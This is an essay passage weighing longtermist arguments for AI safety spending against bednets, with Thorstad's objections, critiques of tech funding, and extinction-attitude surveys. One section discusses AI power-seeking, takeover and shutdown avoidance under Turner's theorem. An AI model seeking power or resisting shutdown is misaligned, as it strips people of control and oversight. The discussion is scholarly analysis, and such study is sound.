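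Multiplying 0.1% by 1% gives a reduction in risk of 10^−5 for the whole $1 billion. That sum contains ten million lots of $100, so each lot reduces the risk by 10^−12. With 10^14 future lives at stake, $100 is worth 100 lives. The same method gives these results for their other examples:

| Use of the money | Reduction in extinction risk per $100 | Lives saved per $100, if 10^14 are to come |
|---|---|---|
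| AI safety and policy | 10^−12 | 100 |
| Asteroid detection up to 2012 | 5 × 10^−16 | 0.05 |
| Bednets | Not counted | 0.025 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 2 × 10^−16 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 3 × 10^−19 | 0.00003 |

The figure of 10^14 future lives relies only on the species benchmark and doesn't assume space settlement or digital minds. On that estimate, AI spending is 4,000 times as effective as bednets. Pandemic preparedness and further asteroid detection are less effective than bednets, and would surpass them only if the future held more lives.

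But the most impressive result, the one for AI, has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, and by 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million tracking over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on cost-effectiveness, and the 1% figure is their own guess.

Most of AI's lead over pandemics comes from the assumption that AI risk is much cheaper to reduce. In the paper's pandemic example, a 1% cut in the risk costs $250 billion, which is 250 times the cost it assumes for AI. The AI risk it assumes is only about 22 times as high as the pandemic risk.

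The guess could be far too optimistic and spending on AI safety would still beat bednets. With 10^14 future lives at stake, $1 billion would only have to prevent 0.00025% of AI catastrophes to do as much good as bednets. If a replacement civilisation made extinction 75% less bad, $100 would still do as much good as saving 25 lives. Greaves and MacAskill also say that their argument depends crucially on AI risk being neglected. When they wrote, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus was spending less than $30 million a year on it. Spending has grown since then, so an extra $1 billion would probably achieve less now.

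### Counting only people alive today

The sum also works without future generations. Eight billion people are alive now, and replacing 10^14 with that number gives a much smaller benefit, which depends more on the size of the risk:

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Lives saved per $100, living people only | Lives saved per $100, if 10^14 are to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 1,000 |
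| 10% | 0.8 | 10,000 |

Bednets save 0.025 lives, so AI spending saves more once the risk is above about 0.3%. At Hubinger's 10%, it saves 32 times as many. Someone who accepts his estimate and the 1% guess can prefer AI spending to bednets without assuming anything about the far future.

Even at a risk of 0.1%, AI spending would match bednets if 25 billion lives were at stake, counting the eight billion people alive now and another 17 billion. At ten billion lives per century, those 17 billion would be born in less than two hundred years. Over the million years of the species benchmark, AI spending would do better than bednets by an enormous margin instead of a narrow one, so the case could withstand a larger error in the 1% figure. With only living people counted and a risk of 10%, the case fails if that figure is more than 32 times too high. It might be that far off, because a high risk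 could mean that the problem is hard to solve with money.

An argument that counts only living people also assumes that the catastrophe would happen within their lifetimes, so it depends on when powerful AI arrives. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. In its next update, the project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. If AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe follows soon after that milestone, most of the people it might kill have already been born. If such AI arrived only in 2100, most of today's adults would be dead, and the argument would have to count people not yet born.

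Some researchers argue for preventing catastrophes for the sake of people alive today. Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* states that one need not be a longtermist to worry about AI's largest risks, since ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify the concern. It cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on prevention for the benefit of their present citizens. They think the longtermist argument is unsuitable for a democracy because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

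Governments also accept a much higher cost per life saved than the cost of saving a life with bednets. The United States has about 340 million people, so reducing the risk by 10^−5 would save 3,400 lives on average. At $1 billion, that is about $294,000 per life, while US agencies commonly approve safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved. A government could therefore justify the spending even if the risk were only 0.1%, without counting future citizens or people abroad, provided that the 1% is roughly right.

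## What are the main objections to reasoning on this scale?

Preventing a catastrophe saves trillions of future lives only if nothing else ends humanity soon afterwards. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists who think this century is very dangerous have given little reason to expect later centuries to be safe. Other critics say that talk of the distant future serves the technology industry and draws attention away from present injustice. Psychologists have found that most people don't judge extinction as longtermists do, at least until someone asks them to consider the long term.

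### When every century is dangerous

Thorstad starts from a simple model of Ord's, in which every century of human survival has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)^2, and so on. Adding up the value of all future centuries, each weighted by the chance of surviving it, gives the future an expected value of *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

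If every century carries Ord's risk of 1 in 6, the expected future is worth five centuries. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the risk after it, would raise that to only six. Whatever the level of risk, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century. Halving a 20% risk is worth no more than halving a 2% risk, because the survivors of a more dangerous century face equally dangerous centuries afterwards.

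Whether Earth stays habitable for a million years or a billion makes almost no difference to this result. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity has a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the point to a well-known sum by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there would be 10^16 future lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. The reduction sounds tiny, but the risk in question is that of extinction at any time in ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century must fall to about 1.8 in a million, some 90,000 times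 lower than Ord's estimate for this one. (The paper gives 1.6 in a million, but its formula gives 1.8.)

Reducing this century's risk is worth somewhat more if later centuries are more valuable. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, removing this century's risk is worth six centuries like ours. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction, removing the risk is worth nearly 1,100 such centuries, but only if the expansion starts at once. Halving the risk in this century and every later one is worth six centuries.

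The figure can be much larger if the danger is temporary, as the time of perils hypothesis holds. If the risk is 1 in 6 per century for two centuries and 1 in 10,000 per century after that, the safe period would last 9,999 centuries on average. Humanity would have a 69% chance of reaching it, and removing this century's risk would raise that to 83%, a gain of about 1,390 expected centuries.

The result depends on how soon safety comes and how complete it is. This table applies Thorstad's formula to Ord's 1 in 6:

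| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Gain if later risk is 1 in 100 | Gain if later risk is 1 in 1,000 | Gain if later risk is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 centuries | 139 centuries | 1,389 centuries |
| 10 | 4 | 33 | 324 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 6 | 53 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

The right-hand column is very optimistic. Its 1 in 10,000 is Ord's figure for natural risk alone, so total risk would be that low only if people had eliminated almost every human-made danger. The bednet comparison's figure of 10^14 future lives at stake depends on a similar assumption.

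Without that assumption, spending to reduce AI risk looks much less impressive, though still good. In the earlier estimate, which assumed an AI risk of 10% and 10^14 lives to come, $100 was worth 10,000 lives. If total risk stays at 1 in 6 in every century, $100 is worth about six lives. That is still 240 times what bednets achieve, provided that $1 billion really would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today, but he disputes the claim that its value is astronomical.

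For other risks, the correction can reverse the ranking, because preventing one catastrophe achieves less if another is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. One published estimate put the cost of a $250 billion biosecurity programme at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

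### Reasons to expect a safer future

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser as its technology becomes more powerful. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how wisdom could reduce the risk by a factor of more than a thousand. Closer cooperation between countries would help, for instance, because a world government would care about everyone's safety and not just that of one country's citizens. But China and India each already contain over 15% of the world's people, so unification would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven.

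Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, this can eventually push the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he points out that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the danger comes from new technology. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that can steer asteroids away from Earth can steer them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay.

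Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these account for a tiny part of Ord's 1 in 6 estimate. A spaceship could carry an engineered disease to Mars, and an AI able to take over the Earth could probably deal with a Martian colony. Settlements around distant stars would be safer because any threat would take years to reach them, but they probably won't exist for many millennia, and the table shows how little the hypothesis helps if the danger lasts even fifty centuries.

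Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI itself could end the danger, saying in a footnote that he lacks the space for it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post replying to him, relies heavily on this argument. The threat of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a danger humanity faces only once. A benign AI with a permanent advantage over its competitors might then neutralise the other threats.

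Surviving the arrival of AI would not be enough to secure a long future. Subtracting Ord's 1 in 10 for AI from his total of 1 in 6 leaves 1 in 15, and if that risk recurred every century, the expected future would be only 14 centuries. The AI would therefore also have to prevent engineered pandemics and any other dangers people invent. To do that permanently, it would need much the same power as the AI rulers in the lock-in scenarios, and people would have to be sure its goals were good before giving it that power.

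The post puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, which its author called a subjective judgement when a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%. Still, the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely to matter. With a 5% chance that the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 after two centuries, and a 95% chance that it never falls, removing this century's risk is worth about 70 centuries, compared with about eight if the chance of that fall is 0.5%.

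Uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high. Humanity could expect to last 1,000 years at a 0.1% risk and 10,000 years at 0.01%. If the two risks are equally likely, the expected future is the average, 5,500 years.

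Thorstad is right that a long habitable window doesn't make the expected future long, and that longtermists have to argue for a time of perils, in which risk is high now but a safer period follows. But his lowest figure, one century, requires near certainty that the safer period will never come, and his arguments don't justify that much confidence, particularly because they leave out AI.

### If the case for AI risk is weaker

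Many longtermists call AI the leading existential risk of this century. Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that if the arguments for this claim are weaker than longtermists think, part of the case for longtermism is weaker too. He examines the argument that capable AI systems will seek power because it makes almost any goal easier to achieve, and that they may permanently take it from people.

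Thorstad agrees that power is useful for many goals but denies that this makes an AI takeover likely. He writes that money would help him achieve most of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might likewise have goals that limit what it would do to gain power.

He also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved that under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an ideal agent tends to keep its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. The theorem then implies that most agents would choose Dreamland, since it offers the most options, so designers could make AI safe just by offering it. If that seems absurd, because a sensible agent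 would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting options is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

His evidence about actual AI systems is thinner. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do when acting on its own. Gaps in the main arguments for a risk also don't show that the risk is low.

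The longtermist calculation would mostly hold even with a much lower estimate of AI risk, because the original comparison with bednets assumed a risk of only 0.1%, a hundredth of Ord's figure. The argument that counts only living people is more vulnerable to a lower estimate, because it needs a risk above about 0.3%.

Thorstad's two objections are also in tension, because if AI is less dangerous, the expected future is longer and there is more to gain from reducing the remaining risk. *High risk, low reward* presents this as a dilemma for longtermists, because optimists about the future have trouble finding ways to improve it and pessimists have less of a future to save.

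### Whose interests long-term thinking serves

Kemper contrasts deep time with what he calls microtime, the speed of computer operations too fast for people to notice. He says the technology industry uses up the products of deep time to create microtime, by mining metals that took billions of years to form and burning fossil fuels to power its data centres. One fibre-optic cable runs through the Allegheny Mountains to save 1.3 milliseconds on trades between Chicago and New York.

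Kemper argues that the industry's leaders fund longtermism because it makes such costs look small beside the enormous future that technology will supposedly bring. His main example is the Clock of the Long Now, which is meant to make people think in millennia. Jeff Bezos gave it $42 million, while Amazon, the company he founded, made its money from one-click shopping and same-day delivery.

The clock also appears in *Dangers of Deep Time*, written for a 2023 symposium in Oslo, as an example of "chronowashing", or claiming to care about the long term without changing how one behaves. This is the first of six dangers the text lists. The others are that deep time might leave the myth of progress unchallenged, encourage people to believe they can manage the planet, make humanity seem insignificant, hide the differences between societies, or lead people to put possible future people before actual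 ones. Since the same idea is blamed for making people feel both too powerful and too insignificant, the danger must depend on how they use it. The text also credits deep time with countering short-term thinking.

In *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, Kessler (2024) is more concerned with how longtermists treat the past. People who believed in progress looked to history for evidence that life was improving, while longtermists look mainly to projections of the future. Kessler thinks this hides how the present became so unequal. For example, enslaved people on the Codrington Plantation in Barbados produced wealth for All Souls College in Oxford, the city where much longtermist philosophy began. A theory that ranks actions by their effect on the far future gives the descendants of those people no special claim.

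One claim these critics make is that longtermism serves powerful people, and there is some evidence for it. According to Kessler, a funder set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife has given $480 million to causes it labels longtermist, and Moskovitz was also among Anthropic's main early backers. But an idea can be useful to rich people and still be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms, for example, profit from a justified fear of fire. The funding is a good reason to scrutinize the numbers that nobody can measure, such as the 1% guess about AI spending, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

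The industry's interests are also mixed. Ord worries about AI more than any other risk, and acting on that worry could mean restricting the companies whose founders fund longtermist work. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies have kept building more powerful systems.

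The other claim is that it is wrong to neglect people who are suffering now for the sake of people who may never exist. If so, the longtermist argument fails ethically, no matter who pays for the work. Longtermists can reply that people alive today would also gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, and that if the risk is high enough, this benefit alone would justify the spending. That is a good defense of spending on AI safety but a poor defense of spending on settling other galaxies, which would do little for anyone alive now.

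The conflict is sharpest when the estimates of future lives are largest. Kessler quotes Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. That figure assumes at least 10^40 future lives, which would require settling space and probably digital minds. With the 10^14 lives of the species benchmark, the same reduction is worth a millionth of one life. So people can accept the geological timescale without accepting such extreme trade-offs.

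Kessler also objects to a passage in which the longtermist philosopher Nick Beckstead suggests that saving a life in a rich country may matter more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more. In practice other things are not equal, since it costs far less to save a life in a poor country. But Beckstead is still ranking lives by how useful they are to the future, and many people would reject that even if it never changed where anyone gave money.

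### Whether picturing a long future changes people's judgement

Parfit thought extinction would be far worse than a war that left a few survivors, but he expected most people to disagree. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a version of this prediction. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which was worse, the step from no catastrophe to 80% or the step from 80% to 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

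The researchers assigned participants at random to different versions of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. A fourth described a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way", which would follow even the 80% catastrophe. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad:

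| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People focused on existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long and excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The US and Oxford studies replicated most of the pattern, though the effect of sterility in the US was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long-term consequences. The zebra result fits this conclusion, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras.

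A short reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share of people who agreed with Parfit. But neither description of the future gave a number of years, so the experiments don't show whether a million years persuades people more than a thousand. Humanity was also certain to recover from the 80% catastrophe in the description of an excellent future, but only might recover in the simple reminder. Some of the difference in responses to those two versions may therefore come from the certainty of recovery and not from the quality of life.

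The results can't show who is right. People may change their answer because they have noticed something important, or because they guessed from the question which answer the researchers wanted. The participants who read about an excellent future had to assume it would happen, but nobody knows whether the future will be long or good. Even if the 23% rose to 100%, Thorstad's objection would be just as strong, because it concerns how long humanity is likely to last.

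*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five follow-up studies in the United States and China. They did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. In three surveys, 66% to 70% of participants said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, compared with 78% in an American sample from 2019. In one of the US surveys, participants ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight social issues, below healthcare, poverty and education but above transport and car crashes.

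The researchers then tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. Answering that question first lowered the median extinction risk they thought would justify the same priority from 20% to 9.5%. But when they had to choose between spending on extinction risk and on issues such as healthcare and education, they gave extinction no more weight than the other half did.

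In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Longtermists rely on this reasoning, and most participants could apply it correctly in practice questions. Afterwards, the trained participants gave extinction no higher priority than untrained participants did, and their median estimate of its likelihood this century was 5%, compared with 12% among the untrained.
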